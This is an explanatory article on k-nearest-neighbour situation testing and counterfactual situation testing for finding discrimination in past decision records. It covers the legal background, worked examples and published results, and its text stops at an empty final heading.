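# Salvatore Ruggieri's k-NN situation testing and counterfactual situation testing

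## What is situation testing, and why apply it to records of past decisions?

k-nearest-neighbour situation testing (k-NN situation testing, or ST) and counterfactual situation testing (CST) are two methods for finding possible discrimination in records of past decisions, such as a bank's loan files or an employer's hiring files. Binh Thanh Luong, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini published the first in 2011. Jose Alvarez and Ruggieri published the second in 2023 and extended it in 2025, using a causal model to choose whom to compare. Ruggieri, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, has worked since 2008 on discrimination discovery, the search for discriminatory practices in databases of past decisions.

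Both methods imitate a legal procedure called situation testing. An investigator sends two people who differ only in a protected trait to ask for the same thing, and compares the answers they get. A protected trait is one, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids unequal treatment. The people the law protects in this way are called the protected group.

### One pair of applicants

Suppose that an equality body, a public institution that helps victims of discrimination, suspects an employer of turning away applicants of Moroccan origin. Its staff answer one vacancy with two applications, from "Sofie" and from "Fatima". Verhaeghe (2024), in *Equality Bodies using Situation Testing*, a summary of a course for staff of such bodies, explains how to build the pair. The investigators pick popular names and try them out beforehand, because a name can suggest a social class or a degree of religiosity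 as well as an origin. They give the two candidates comparable education and experience. They also decide at random which CV carries which name, so that a slightly better CV does not always favour the same side. (Verhaeghe keeps the term "situation testing" for tests with personal contact and calls a purely written one "correspondence testing". The reasoning is the same.)

If the employer invites Sofie and rejects Fatima, their qualifications cannot explain the difference. The cause could be origin or chance, such as a tired recruiter who stopped reading halfway down the pile, and one pair of applications is not enough to tell which. According to a simulation that Verhaeghe cites, an investigator usually needs about ten correspondence tests on the same decision-maker to draw a statistical conclusion. The number rises with the share of applications that get no answer and with the certainty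 required. Few employers advertise often enough for that many tests, but estate agents with many rental listings do.

The procedure has other limits. Equality bodies lack the money and staff for it, and testers who are repeatedly rejected may need psychological support. Critics call it entrapment because the employer never consented. It also covers only the first stage of a decision. Verhaeghe advises testers to politely decline any interview, so investigators don't learn who would have got the job or at what salary. Nor can testers be used to examine decisions that have already been made. In *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery*, Ruggieri and Turini go further and describe randomised experiments as either impossible or not cost-effective for analysing discrimination.

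### What a claimant has to show

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a similar situation because of a protected trait. Chopin and Germaine (2026), in *A comparative analysis of non-discrimination law in Europe 2025*, found that most EU member states let the claimant use a past comparator, such as a previous employee, or a hypothetical one. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the decision-maker cannot justify the rule. In January 2024, for example, Romania's equality body found that a local council had indirectly discriminated against Roma by taking points from applicants for social housing if their children had dropped out of school.

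A matched pair tests for direct discrimination. Sofie and Fatima have the same qualifications by design, so their test cannot detect a requirement that few people of Fatima's origin can meet.

Either kind is hard to prove. Ringelheim observes in *The burden of proof in anti-discrimination proceedings* that discrimination often leaves no material trace, and that the discriminator often holds any revealing documents that do exist. EU law therefore divides the burden of proof. The claimant presents facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the respondent must then prove that there was none. Such facts are prima facie evidence, which is strong enough to call for a justification from the decision-maker but does not prove unlawful discrimination. According to Mealha (2026), in *Proving discrimination*, the claimant needs to establish a protected characteristic, less favourable treatment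 or effects, and an apparent causal link between them.

An Irish case shows the two steps. A police officer with disabilities applied for promotion to sergeant along with about 200 eligible colleagues, almost all of whom succeeded. Her superiors told her that "medical grounds" had held her up. Chopin and Germaine report that in 2023 the Workplace Relations Commission found that her evidence made a prima facie case and that the police had failed to rebut it. The Commission awarded her 50,000 euros.

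How much a live test helps a claimant depends on the country. The Handbook on European non-discrimination law, in *Procedural issues in non-discrimination law*, confirms only that some national jurisdictions accept such evidence. Verhaeghe advises that one test showing unequal treatment is generally enough to shift the burden of proof, but recommends more than one to convince the judge. Farkas (2024), in training slides for judges, leaves open whether a single test can prove a discriminatory practice. Courts have also yet to settle some practical points, including whether a fictitious candidate counts, whether testers may record a phone call without consent, and how closely the two applications must match. Belgian judges have differed on the last point.

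Testers can sometimes sue. The same handbook reports, under *Circumstances irrelevant for the finding of discrimination*, that Sweden's Supreme Court allowed a group of law students who had tested nightclubs and restaurants to bring proceedings, even though such testers go to collect evidence rather than as ordinary customers. In the Belgian city of Ghent, academics first tested estate agents without warning and then told them about the tests. A local organisation then ran tests meant for legal use, including repeat tests on 12 agents who had discriminated, and the campaign ended in legal action against two of them.

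Courts also accept evidence that involves no testers. In December 2022, France's Court of Cassation admitted an analysis of employees' surnames, which found that people with European-sounding names had received more of the permanent posts and people with other names more of the repeated short-term contracts. Chopin and Germaine report that the court held this sufficient for a prima facie case. Getting such data is difficult. Mealha points out that the EU's anti-discrimination directives give claimants no general right of access to the other side's records, though a refusal to disclose can help to establish a presumption of discrimination.

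### Group rates and rules, before 2011

Like the French surname analysis, early work on discrimination in data compared groups. If p1 is the share of the protected group that a decision-maker refused and p2 is the share of everyone else that they refused, an analyst can report the difference, p1 − p2, or the ratio, p1/p2. If an employer refuses 64 of 100 women and 38 of 100 men, the difference is 0.26 and the ratio is about 1.7.

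A single figure for a whole database can miss discrimination confined to a subgroup, such as older women who want to buy a used car. From 2008, Dino Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini therefore used rule mining to search for subgroups with large gaps. A rule has the form "if these attributes, then this decision", and its confidence is the share of people matching the "if" part who received that decision. The lecture slides *Discrimination Discovery* illustrate the calculation with two rules, in which the decision-maker denies the benefit to 25% of all New York applicants and 75% of black New York applicants. Dividing the second confidence by the first gives the "extended lift", here 3, and the analyst flags any rule whose lift reaches a chosen threshold.

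The slides also apply this to the German credit dataset, a widely used set of 1,000 bank customer records. Among customers with no known savings, 18% had a bad credit rating. Among women in that group who were or had been married, the share was 27%, a lift of about 1.5, well below a threshold of 3. Among customers borrowing to buy a used car, 17% had a bad credit rating, but among the women in that group who were or had been married and were about 53 or older, the share was 100%, a lift of about 6. A subgroup this narrow may contain very few people, and a court can conclude little from a confidence of 100% without knowing how many.

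Rules could also expose indirect discrimination. Suppose a lender never looks at race but refuses most applicants from one neighbourhood. An analyst who knows from other sources that nearly everyone there is black can infer a high refusal rate for the neighbourhood's black applicants.

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini's 2011 paper starts from a legal objection to group rates. A group rate mixes people who differ in qualifications that can lawfully affect the decision, so a respondent can challenge it in court. For example, a job might require a driving licence, though the employer occasionally hires someone still learning to drive. The invented figures below split the earlier 64 refused women and 38 refused men by whether they had a licence.

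| Applicants | Women refused | Men refused |
|---|---|---|
| With a licence | 10 of 40 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Without a licence | 54 of 60 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| All | 64 of 100 (64%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

Within each row, the employer treats women and men alike. The whole gap of 0.26 arises because fewer women have a licence. Yet the employer accepts women at only 58% of the rate for men (36% against 62%). Under the US four-fifths rule, which Ruggieri and Turini cite, any figure below 80% is prima facie evidence of adverse impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. The employer would answer that drivers need licences, which is a good defence if the job really involves driving.

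Mixing applicants with and without a licence can also hide discrimination. Suppose 80 of the 100 women hold a licence but only 40 of the 100 men do. The employer refuses 40% of the licensed women, 25% of the licensed men, and 90% of applicants without a licence. In total, it refuses 50 women and 64 men, so the group figures favour women even though licensed women are refused more often than licensed men.

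The objection makes group figures easy to contest and weak evidence about any one person, though they still have some value, as the French judgment on surnames shows. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini had already seen part of the problem in 2009, when they proposed a check for genuine job requirements. The slides illustrate it with an employer in New York who rejects 58% of the women who apply and 81% of the applicants who cannot drive a truck; 91% of the women cannot drive one. The analyst picks a number p close to 1 and accepts the requirement as the explanation if the rejection rate among people who fail it is at least p times the rate among women, and at least a share p of the women fail it. Both conditions hold here for any p up to 0.91, so the analyst drops the suspicion of discrimination. But if the employer rejected all of the 9% of women who can drive a truck because they are women,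 the check would not reveal it.

The mining algorithms also accepted only categories, so the analyst first had to divide ages, incomes, wages and interest rates into ranges. The used-car rule, for example, depends on a cutoff at 52.6 years, so it covers a woman of 53 but not a woman of 52. The output was a long list of separate rules, each describing one small niche of possible discrimination, with no overall account of who had suffered discrimination and who had not.

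### Finding the testers in the records

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini started with one refused person and looked for her "testers" among people whose cases the decision-maker had already decided, rather than starting with a group and measuring how often its members were refused. Fatima therefore doesn't need Sofie to apply alongside her. The analyst searches last year's applicants for people with files similar to Fatima's, some of Sofie's origin and some of Fatima's, and compares the decisions the two groups received.

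The analyst can find similar records with k-nearest neighbours, a standard machine learning technique. The analyst defines a distance between two records that is small when they resemble each other, then keeps the k records closest to a given person's, with k chosen in advance, such as 4 or 16. The distance can use age and income as plain numbers, so the analyst doesn't need to divide them into ranges.

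For discrimination testing, the distance covers only attributes that may lawfully influence the decision, so it includes a driving licence but not sex. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) describes the comparison in legal terms. The complainant is the person who may have been discriminated against, and the comparator is a similar person outside the protected group whose outcome is used to check the claim. Most European definitions of direct discrimination allow a comparator "from the past", so an earlier applicant can serve as one.

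An analyst working from past records has less control than an investigator running a live test. The investigator writes both CVs and knows that they match, whereas the comparators in old records are real people who are only similar, and only in the recorded attributes. If the employer rejected Fatima over a poor reference that never entered the database, comparing her with her nearest neighbours will not reveal it.

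## How does the 2011 method find and correct discrimination, and how well does it work?

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini describe their method in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention* (2011). The method has two uses. In discovery, an analyst looks for people whom a decision-maker may have discriminated against and describes what they have in common. In prevention, the analyst changes the recorded decisions in those cases before training a model on the data, so the model doesn't learn to repeat the original decisions. Both uses start with the same test, which the analyst runs on each refused member of the protected group.

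### Testing one refusal

The analyst first chooses the attributes that may lawfully affect the decision, such as income, length of employment, savings and loan purpose, and then measures how far apart two applicants are on each. For a numerical attribute such as income, this is the difference between the two values in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely values vary. For a categorical attribute such as loan purpose, it is 0 if the applicants match and 1 if they don't. The distance between the applicants is the average of these figures. If their incomes differ by half a standard deviation and their lengths of employment by one, and they have the same kind of savings but different loan purposes, their distance is (0.5 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.625.

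When a lender refuses a woman (the complainant), the analyst finds the k women closest to her (the control group) and the k men closest to her (the test group). The refusal gap, diff = p1 − p2, is the share of the control group that the lender refused (p1) minus the share of the test group that it refused (p2).

Suppose that k is 16 and the lender refused 12 of the 16 women and 6 of the 16 men. Then p1 is 0.75, p2 is 0.375 and the gap is 0.375. With so few people, part of that gap could be chance, so the analyst subtracts a margin of error taken from the Wald confidence interval, a standard formula for the difference between two shares:

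margin = 1.96 × √(p1(1 − p1)/k + p2(1 − p2)/k) ≈ 0.318

The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The corrected gap is 0.375 − 0.318, or about 0.057. If this gap reaches a threshold t, the analyst labels the woman as discriminated against. She gets the label at t = 0.05 but not at t = 0.10.

A single decision can change the result. If the lender had refused seven of the men instead of six, the margin would exceed the gap and there would be no corrected gap. The result also depends on k. With 32 neighbours on each side and the same shares refused, the margin falls to about 0.225 and the corrected gap rises to 0.150, which is enough for the label at either threshold.

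The margin also accounts for chance in only one comparison, but an analyst may run hundreds. If a lender refused 1,000 women and never discriminated, the gap would still exceed the margin in roughly 25 cases.

### Describing the cases and correcting the data

To discover patterns among the labelled people, the analyst trains a decision tree to predict who has the label. The tree sorts people through a series of yes-or-no conditions, and each path through it describes a kind of applicant, such as women asking for large loans over long periods.

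Luong, Ruggieri and Turini tried this on the German credit data with k = 32 and t = 0.10. Their tree selected 59 women, including 50 of the 65 labelled women, which gives a precision of 0.847 and a recall of 0.769. (The paper describes the recall as a share of the protected group, but it is a share of the labelled women.) Both figures come from the records used to train the tree, so they measure how well it summarises the labels, not how well it would do on new applicants or whether the labels are right.

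The dataset turned out to be a poor choice. *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, explains that the coding of the widely used version contained severe errors. One code covers both women who are or have been married and single men, so nobody can recover an applicant's sex from the data. The group that the 2011 paper treats as women therefore includes an unknown number of men. A "bad" rating also means that a borrower broke the contract, not that the bank refused a loan. The example still illustrates the procedure, but it is not evidence that a German bank discriminated against women.

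To prevent discrimination, the analyst changes each refusal labelled discriminatory to an acceptance and trains a classifier on the altered data. This was tested on Adult, a dataset of US census records that shows whether each person's income is above or below $50,000. Before the correction, a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, produced 6.61% discriminatory refusals. After it, the figure was 0.61%, while accuracy fell only from 85.28% to 84.70%.

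That is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy. But the same k-NN test is used to choose which records to change and to measure the result, so if it mislabels people, the error affects both steps. Adult also records incomes, which result from many employers' decisions and people's own choices, so a low income is not a refusal by anyone in particular. According to the paper, very few Adult cases pass strict significance tests.

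Changing every labelled refusal can also overcorrect. In the worked example, suppose all 12 refused women near the complainant also have the label. After the change, the data contain no refusals among those 16 women and six among the 16 men, so the gap is as large as before but now favours women.

### A test on research funding

*Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation* (Romei, Ruggieri and Turini, 2013) applied the method to real decisions. The data covered 3,790 proposals submitted to the Italian Ministry of University and Research's 2008 call for young scientists. The call had two programmes, one for untenured applicants aged up to 33 and one for tenured applicants aged up to 39. Peer reviewers scored each proposal on four criteria, and only those with full marks on all four went on to an interview.

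The study tests only the peer review. Reviewers worked from documents whose main contents, such as budgets and the number of publications, were in the database. The interview panel also saw how applicants spoke and answered questions, which the database did not record.

In the untenured programme, 31 of 923 proposals led by women passed peer review, against 43 of 881 led by men. In the tenured programme, 31 of 792 proposals led by women passed, against 100 of 1,194 led by men. Before using the k-NN test, the authors ran a logistic regression on each programme to compare women and men with the same recorded characteristics. Women's odds of passing were 0.72 times men's in the untenured programme, a difference that could be due to chance, and 0.42 times men's in the tenured one, a difference significant at the 99% level. The authors wanted to know whether the gap between women and men was concentrated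 in particular kinds of proposal. An analyst using regression can check this only by guessing the kinds in advance.

They set k at 8 and t at 0.10 and labelled 26% of the women's rejected proposals in the untenured programme and 38% in the tenured one. They compared the raw gap with t and left significance testing to a later stage. With eight neighbours on each side, the gap moves in steps of 0.125, so a label required only one extra rejection among the eight women's proposals. The margin from the 2011 paper would have cancelled a gap that small.

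A rough calculation from the published pass rates suggests that if the method had picked each set of eight proposals at random instead of by similarity, about 26% of cases in the untenured programme and 40% in the tenured one would still have reached the threshold. Even if women and men had passed at the same rate, chance alone would have produced about 21% and 28%. A label on a single proposal is therefore weak evidence that the applicant suffered discrimination.

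The authors next trained classifiers to describe the labelled proposals. The most accurate classifier for each programme was a decision tree, but the two trees had 2,051 and 4,645 end points, far too many for a legal expert to check. So they selected four readable rules from their ten best models and ran a regression on the proposals each rule covered.

| Proposals covered | Men's passed | Women's passed | Women's odds of passing relative to men's |
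|---|---|---|---|
| Untenured: life sciences, at least two young researchers costing €244,000 or more, at most 12 publications, averaging 8.4 or more authors | 2 of 8 | 0 of 25 | 0.19 (significant at 90%) |
| Tenured: physical and analytical chemistry, total cost of at least €1,358,000, applicant aged 35 or under | 2 of 9 | 0 of 11 | 0.25 (significant at 95%) |
| Untenured: at least €187,000 for young researchers and €70,000 for established ones | 4 of 16 | 0 of 14 | 0.42 (not significant) |
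| Tenured: applicant aged 32 or under, requesting at least €310,000 | 16 of 131 | 1 of 70 | 0.30 (significant at 99%) |

To explain the first rule, Romei and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have fallen back on a stereotype about women because a short publication list with many co-authors gives little evidence of the applicant's own ability. They also found a possible defence for the third rule, since women had budgeted proportionally more for established researchers and the call was meant to fund young ones. The call set no limit on such spending, so whether this justifies the rejections is a legal question.

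The first two rules rest on two successful proposals each. If sex made no difference, both successes would go to men about 5% of the time under the first rule and 19% of the time under the second. The regressions also tested the rules on the same proposals the algorithms had used to find them. A search through many groups will turn up some with large gaps by chance, and retesting them on the same data makes them look more reliable than they are. The fourth rule has the best support, with 201 proposals and 17 successes, but proposals from a new call would be a fairer test of it too.

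Missing information may explain part of the gaps. Men in the tenured programme had published more (48% had over 20 publications, against 37% of women). The distance included the number of publications but not their quality, which the authors could not assess because the data were anonymised. It also used the number of women among a project's lead investigators. That number includes the applicant, so the distance depended partly on her sex, which the comparison was meant to exclude.

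### Where the threshold comes from

Ruggieri and Turini say that laws or regulators should support the choice of t. The 2011 paper gives two legal reference points, a 5% difference for the UK and a ratio of 1.25 for the US, but neither is a statutory test. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, the test is whether a rule puts a group at "a particular disadvantage", and the Act gives no percentage.

The American figure of 1.25 is the inverse of the four-fifths rule (1/0.8). That rule, from guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978, compares the shares of people selected rather than the shares refused. The two comparisons give very different results when a decision-maker refuses nearly everyone. In the tenured Italian programme, reviewers rejected women only 1.05 times as often as men, well below 1.25, but women passed at 46% of the men's rate, far below the rule's 80%.

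The guidelines may not remain in force. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. National Law Review reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026.

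Both figures also concern whole groups of applicants, so an analyst cannot use them to decide how large a gap among 16 or 32 neighbours should count as evidence about one person.

### Planting discrimination in the data

Researchers can rarely tell from real records who suffered discrimination, so they also test detection methods on data they have altered. Pappadà and Pauli (2022), in *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms*, did this with Adult and two sets of New York records, one on the supervision of parolees and one on people in custody. They compared the k-NN gap, with k = 32, against their own measure based on coarsened exact matching, which sorts numbers such as age into bands and compares a person only with people in the same bands and categories.

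The protected group was non-white people. To remove discrimination, the authors used methods such as shuffling the race labels among the records. To add it, they changed favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones for up to 10% of the protected group and, in some runs, did the reverse for other people. On Adult, adding discrimination clearly shifted their matching scores and moved the k-NN scores less. They then corrected the altered data with each method and trained a classifier on the result. On Adult, the classifier usually made better predictions after the matching correction.

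Pappadà and Pauli suggest that the fixed number of neighbours makes the k-NN measure less sensitive, because matching can use very small groups of close comparators. But their score also varies more by design, because it subtracts the success rate of matched white people from the person's own outcome, which is either 0 or 1, whereas the k-NN gap compares two averages. A refused person whose white matches succeeded 80% of the time scores −0.8, even if similar people of her own race succeeded just as often. They compared the distributions of the scores but did not count how many of the people whose outcomes they had changed each method identified. Their results are therefore a reason to doubt the sensitivity of the k-NN test, but do not establish that matching finds more of the people who were discriminated against.

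### Choosing the neighbours

The results also depend on k, the number of neighbours the analyst uses. When k is very small, one unusual decision can create or remove a gap. As k grows, the neighbours become less similar to the complainant. If they included everyone, each woman would get the same score, the overall difference between women's and men's refusal rates, which is the group comparison the method was meant to improve on. Romei and colleagues tried values of 4, 8, 16 and 32 and recommend examining several, but a court would still need a reason to prefer one.

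The choice of attributes is just as open. A postcode may say something lawful about an applicant's finances, or it may stand in for race. If the analyst includes it, a black applicant's nearest white neighbours may be the few who live in her area, and a lender who refuses the whole area will seem to treat everyone alike. (Even lawful attributes may differ between women and men because of sex itself, an objection that led to the later causal method.)

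The distance in the 2011 paper also gives every attribute equal weight. A difference in loan purpose counts as much as a difference in credit history, even if the lender hardly considers the purpose. Lenders and Calders (2021), in *Learning a Fair Distance Function for Situation Testing*, propose learning the weights from the data. Their algorithm looks for weights that put people with the same outcome close together and people with different outcomes far apart. It compares women only with women and men only with men, so that an attribute gains no weight just because it differs between the sexes. They prove that an attribute's ideal weight is zero if it is related to the outcome only through sex, as height would be if it predicted wages only because men are taller and better paid.

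Lenders's doctoral thesis, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (2024), includes this work and describes the tests. They used simulated data in which wages depended on skill and working hours, with up to seven irrelevant attributes included. Some women's wages were then changed from high to low. The learned distance was better than the 2011 distance at finding the affected women, especially when there were several irrelevant attributes.

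Nobody knows the right answer for Adult, so Lenders compared the neighbours that each distance selected. One woman had a capital gain of $5,455, and capital gain is closely related to income. Her ten nearest neighbours had an average gain of $1,956 under the 2011 distance and $5,092 under the learned distance. But only three of the neighbours selected by the learned distance shared her marital status, while all ten selected by the 2011 distance did.

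Lenders and Calders also suggest choosing the k that best predicts men's outcomes from those of similar men, and setting t above nearly all the scores that refused men receive. Both steps assume that the decision-maker treated men fairly. Iritie and Lenders object in *From Laws to Algorithms* that some men may have benefited from favouritism, which would distort the threshold.

They also drop the fixed k. The analyst instead compares a person with everyone within a set distance, and gives no score if nobody from the other group is that close. They then test whether the gap is statistically significant. The standard test for two shares needs at least five acceptances and five refusals in each group. When the numbers are smaller, they use a test that treats the gap as a single share. The person gets no score if there are too few people even for that test, or if the result is not significant.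 The worked example above would need the single-share test, because the lender accepted only four of the 16 women.

The learned weights reflect which attributes went along with past decisions, not which ones the law allows. If a bank marked down both women and men for living in a mostly black neighbourhood, the algorithm would treat the neighbourhood as relevant when it compared them. Lenders recommends using the method to flag possible cases and having a human auditor judge whether the nearest neighbours are similar enough.

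## How does counterfactual situation testing change the comparison?

Situation testing (ST) takes the complainant's file as given and looks for men with similar files, however the analyst weights the attributes. But if employers have paid her less because she is a woman, her salary already reflects her sex. A lender who refuses both her and a man on the same salary may be passing that disadvantage on. Counterfactual situation testing (CST) compares her with men whose files resemble the one she would have had as a man.

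### The objection to holding everything else equal

The objection comes from a law review article by Issa Kohler-Hausmann, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019). Kohler-Hausmann criticises the usual way of thinking about discrimination, which is to imagine the same person with a different race and everything else unchanged, and to attribute any difference in outcome to race. The title refers to a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. The make-up changes only his appearance, but if he had been white from birth, his education, class and manner of speaking might all have been different. Changing his race while holding those things fixed treats race as little more than skin colour.

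The same reasoning affects court cases. None of the 95 defendants in 18 New York robbery stings was white, yet a judge held that they had not shown enough even to obtain the government's records. Among other things, they had not identified a white person with a comparable criminal history who had told an informant about robbing drug dealers and whom agents had then left alone. Kohler-Hausmann, who submitted an expert report in the case, argues that a court first needs a view of how race shapes such details and which of them are fair grounds for a decision. Otherwise, nothing limits how many details it can require the people being compared to share.

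James Greiner and Donald Rubin defend the usual approach of studying the decision-maker instead of the applicant. They would ask whether a lender would have decided differently on the same file if it had believed the applicant was a man. An investigator can answer that by changing the name on an application. The question excludes any earlier effects of sex or race on the applicant, on the ground that the lender is not responsible for them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this focus on perceived race as the predominant view in research on causal inference.

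Kohler-Hausmann accepts that live tests can produce evidence of discrimination. She thinks they persuade people because most already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response, not because the tests isolate an effect of race. She would define discrimination as an act that relies on or reproduces the social meaning of a category in a morally objectionable way. That definition requires a moral judgement, and she offers no statistical method to go with it.

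Alvarez and Ruggieri accept Kohler-Hausmann's criticism of the comparison but not her rejection of counterfactual reasoning. They respond by changing the other attributes along with the protected trait. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), they call this "fairness given the difference", a phrase they credit to Kohler-Hausmann's remarks at a 2021 workshop. She neither uses the phrase nor proposes the adjustment in her article.

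### Two possible comparators

In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Alvarez and Ruggieri illustrate the choice of comparator with a university that grants tenure based only on the number of publications. It turns down Clara, a mother with 12 papers. It also turns down Mike, who has 12 papers too, so comparing Clara with him gives no sign of discrimination. But suppose that motherhood has reduced her output by about six papers. Her comparator is then Vincent, who has 18 papers and tenure, and the comparison supports her claim of discrimination.

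An analyst who chooses Mike makes an all-else-equal comparison (*ceteris paribus*), changing the protected trait and holding every other attribute fixed. Choosing Vincent makes the comparison an adjusted one (*mutatis mutandis*), because the analyst also changes the attributes that the trait influences. The all-else-equal comparison suits a claim of direct discrimination, where the question is whether the university treated a woman's 12 papers differently from a man's. Alvarez and Ruggieri designed CST for indirect discrimination, so the university could still try to justify its rule.

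Researchers had already used causal methods in situation testing without this adjustment. In *Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) used a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to help decide which people count as similar, but the people they compared still differed only in protected status.

Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2016) took the opposite approach to CST in *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*. They weighted the unprotected neighbours so that, as a group, they matched the protected group on attributes such as working hours. If women earn less because they work fewer hours, this weighting removes that part of the gap. An analyst using CST could treat the shorter hours as an effect of sex and keep that part of the gap. The choice depends on why the hours differ, which may not be clear from the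 records alone.

### Building the counterfactual

To estimate how many papers Clara would have had, or what a woman would have earned as a man, the analyst needs a structural causal model. This is a set of equations saying how each attribute is produced from its causes and an unobserved individual remainder. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, the extended version of their 2023 paper, explain the model with a simulated bank. Sex affects salary and account balance, and salary also affects balance:

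salary = U₁ − salary penalty (women only)

balance = 0.3 × salary + U₂ − balance penalty (women only)

U₁ and U₂ stand for everything about an applicant that the equations do not explain. The simulation draws the women's penalties at random, with averages of $15,000 for salary and $1,200 for balance.

The paper's example is a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,948. Her counterfactual is a man with $50,796 and $13,852. If the penalties are treated as fixed amounts, those figures imply a salary penalty of $15,796 and a balance penalty of about $1,165. The analyst reaches the counterfactual in three steps:

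1. Abduction: use what is known about the woman to work out her remainders. U₁ is 35,000 + 15,796 = 50,796, and U₂ is 7,948 + 1,165 − 0.3 × 35,000 = −1,387.
2. Action: set her sex to male, which removes both penalties.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the same remainders. The salary is 50,796 and the balance is 0.3 × 50,796 − 1,387, or about 13,852.

Keeping the remainders makes the result her own counterfactual rather than an average man. Her balance was low even for a woman on her salary, so her male counterfactual's balance is also low for a man on his salary.

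The method in the 2023 paper relies on people who know the field to draw the causal graph and on a modelling expert to turn it into equations. It assumes that no hidden factor influences two of the variables at once and that no effect influences its own causes. The paper describes the model as an agreed view of the problem, not necessarily the only one or the correct one.

### Moving the test group

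CST then changes only where ST searches for the test group. The control group is still the k women most similar to the complainant, but the test group is now the k men most similar to her counterfactual. Everyone in both groups is a real applicant with a recorded decision. The counterfactual is used only to find the test group, although a variant also counts the counterfactual's predicted outcome and the complainant's actual one.

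Alvarez and Ruggieri justify the two starting points in terms of effort. If a woman has to work harder than a man to reach the same salary, other women with that salary have faced the same obstacle, so the analyst can compare her with them directly. Before comparing her with men, the analyst has to account for her extra effort.

The refusal gap, written Δp in these papers, is still the share refused in the control group minus the share refused in the test group. The analyst flags a possible case if Δp is greater than τ, the largest acceptable gap, which is 0 in the main experiments. The papers report statistical significance separately, using a one-sided version of the 2011 confidence interval. CST also tests every member of the protected group, whether or not the bank refused her, so it can flag a woman who got her loan if the bank refused enough women like her.

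The simulated bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the balance exceeds $225,000. The paper does not calculate this score for its example, but calculating it shows when moving the test group makes a difference. The table adds an invented second woman with the same shift in salary and balance.

| Applicant | Salary | Balance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's complainant | $35,000 | $7,948 | 74,740 | Refused |
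| Her counterfactual | $50,796 | $13,852 | 120,056 | Refused |
| Second woman | $85,000 | $22,000 | 195,000 | Refused |
| Her counterfactual | $100,796 | $27,904 | 240,316 | Approved |

The paper's complainant should not be flagged. The bank would refuse her, her counterfactual and the applicants close to either of them, so there is no gap. CST flags the second woman because the bank refuses women like her and approves men like her counterfactual. ST does not flag her, because the bank also refuses men with about $85,000 and $22,000. This shift adds 45,316 to the score, so the counterfactual crosses the cutoff only for women who score above about 179,700. Women far below that are poor candidates for a loan with or without the penalties.

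### What each method found

Alvarez and Ruggieri compared the methods on the simulated loans and on data about law school applicants. The table shows the number of people flagged with τ = 0.

| Data and protected trait | CST, k = 15 | ST, k = 15 | CST, k = 250 | ST, k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, sex | 288 | 55 | 534 | 204 |
| Law school, race | 256 | 33 | 503 | 78 |
| Law school, sex | 78 | 77 | 493 | 484 |

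The loan data contain 5,000 applicants, including 1,712 women. The 2023 paper reports that the bank refused 60.9% of the women and 39.2% of the men. Replacing each woman with her counterfactual lowered the women's refusal rate to 38.7%, so the penalties account for essentially the whole difference.

At k = 15, CST flagged 288 women, including all 55 flagged by ST. The other 233 resemble the second woman in the worked example. On average, the bank refused 92% of the women near them, 99% of the men near them and only 5% of the men near their counterfactuals.

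The 55 ST cases need another explanation, because the bank never uses sex and gives a woman and a man with identical figures the same answer. Imperfect matching near the cutoff seems to be most of the explanation. In the published averages for these cases, the women in the control groups score about 224,800, just too low for a loan, and the men in ST's test groups score about 227,900, just high enough. ST also found 45 women whom the bank appeared to favour, while CST found none. Alvarez and Ruggieri see those 45 as a reason to doubt the all-else-equal comparison in data with a known bias against women, but small mismatches around the cutoff would explain them just as well.

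CST's larger count therefore doesn't show that it is more accurate. ST has little to detect here because the bank does not treat similar women and men differently. CST detects a disadvantage that the researchers built into the data, and they gave CST the structure of the model that generated the data.

The law school data describe real applicants, but Alvarez and Ruggieri made up the rule that decides who is admitted. The data cover 21,790 people from a US Law School Admission Council survey, of whom 43.8% are women and 16.1% are non-white. The rule adds 0.6 times an applicant's undergraduate grade average to 0.4 times their score on the LSAT, the law school admission test, and admits anyone above about 20.8, a cutoff based on median entry figures for Yale. The test matters far more than grades, despite its smaller weight, because its scores run to 48 and grades run only to about 4.

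The rule admits 505 people, or 2.3% of applicants. The 2025 paper's figures for successful women (0.8%) and men (1.5%) are shares of all applicants, although the paper describes them as shares of each sex. The 2023 paper gives the success rates within each group, which are 1.88% for women and 2.65% for men, and 0.94% for non-white and 2.58% for white applicants.

CST flagged far more people than ST for race, but almost the same number for sex. This difference comes from the fitted equations in *Mutatis Mutandis*, in which being non-white lowers an applicant's test score by 4.64 points and grade average by 0.22, while being a woman lowers the test score by only 0.61 and raises the grade average by 0.13. Under the admission rule, a non-white applicant's white counterfactual gains about 1.99 points, while a woman's male counterfactual gains about 0.17. For sex, the two methods therefore look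 for comparable men around nearly the same grades and test scores. The result for race depends on treating the whole average gap in grades and test scores as an effect of race.

The results for sex also limit the general finding that CST detects more cases. At k = 25, ST flagged 117 women and CST flagged 106. At k = 15, ST had 57 statistically significant cases and CST had 43.

### Testing race and sex together

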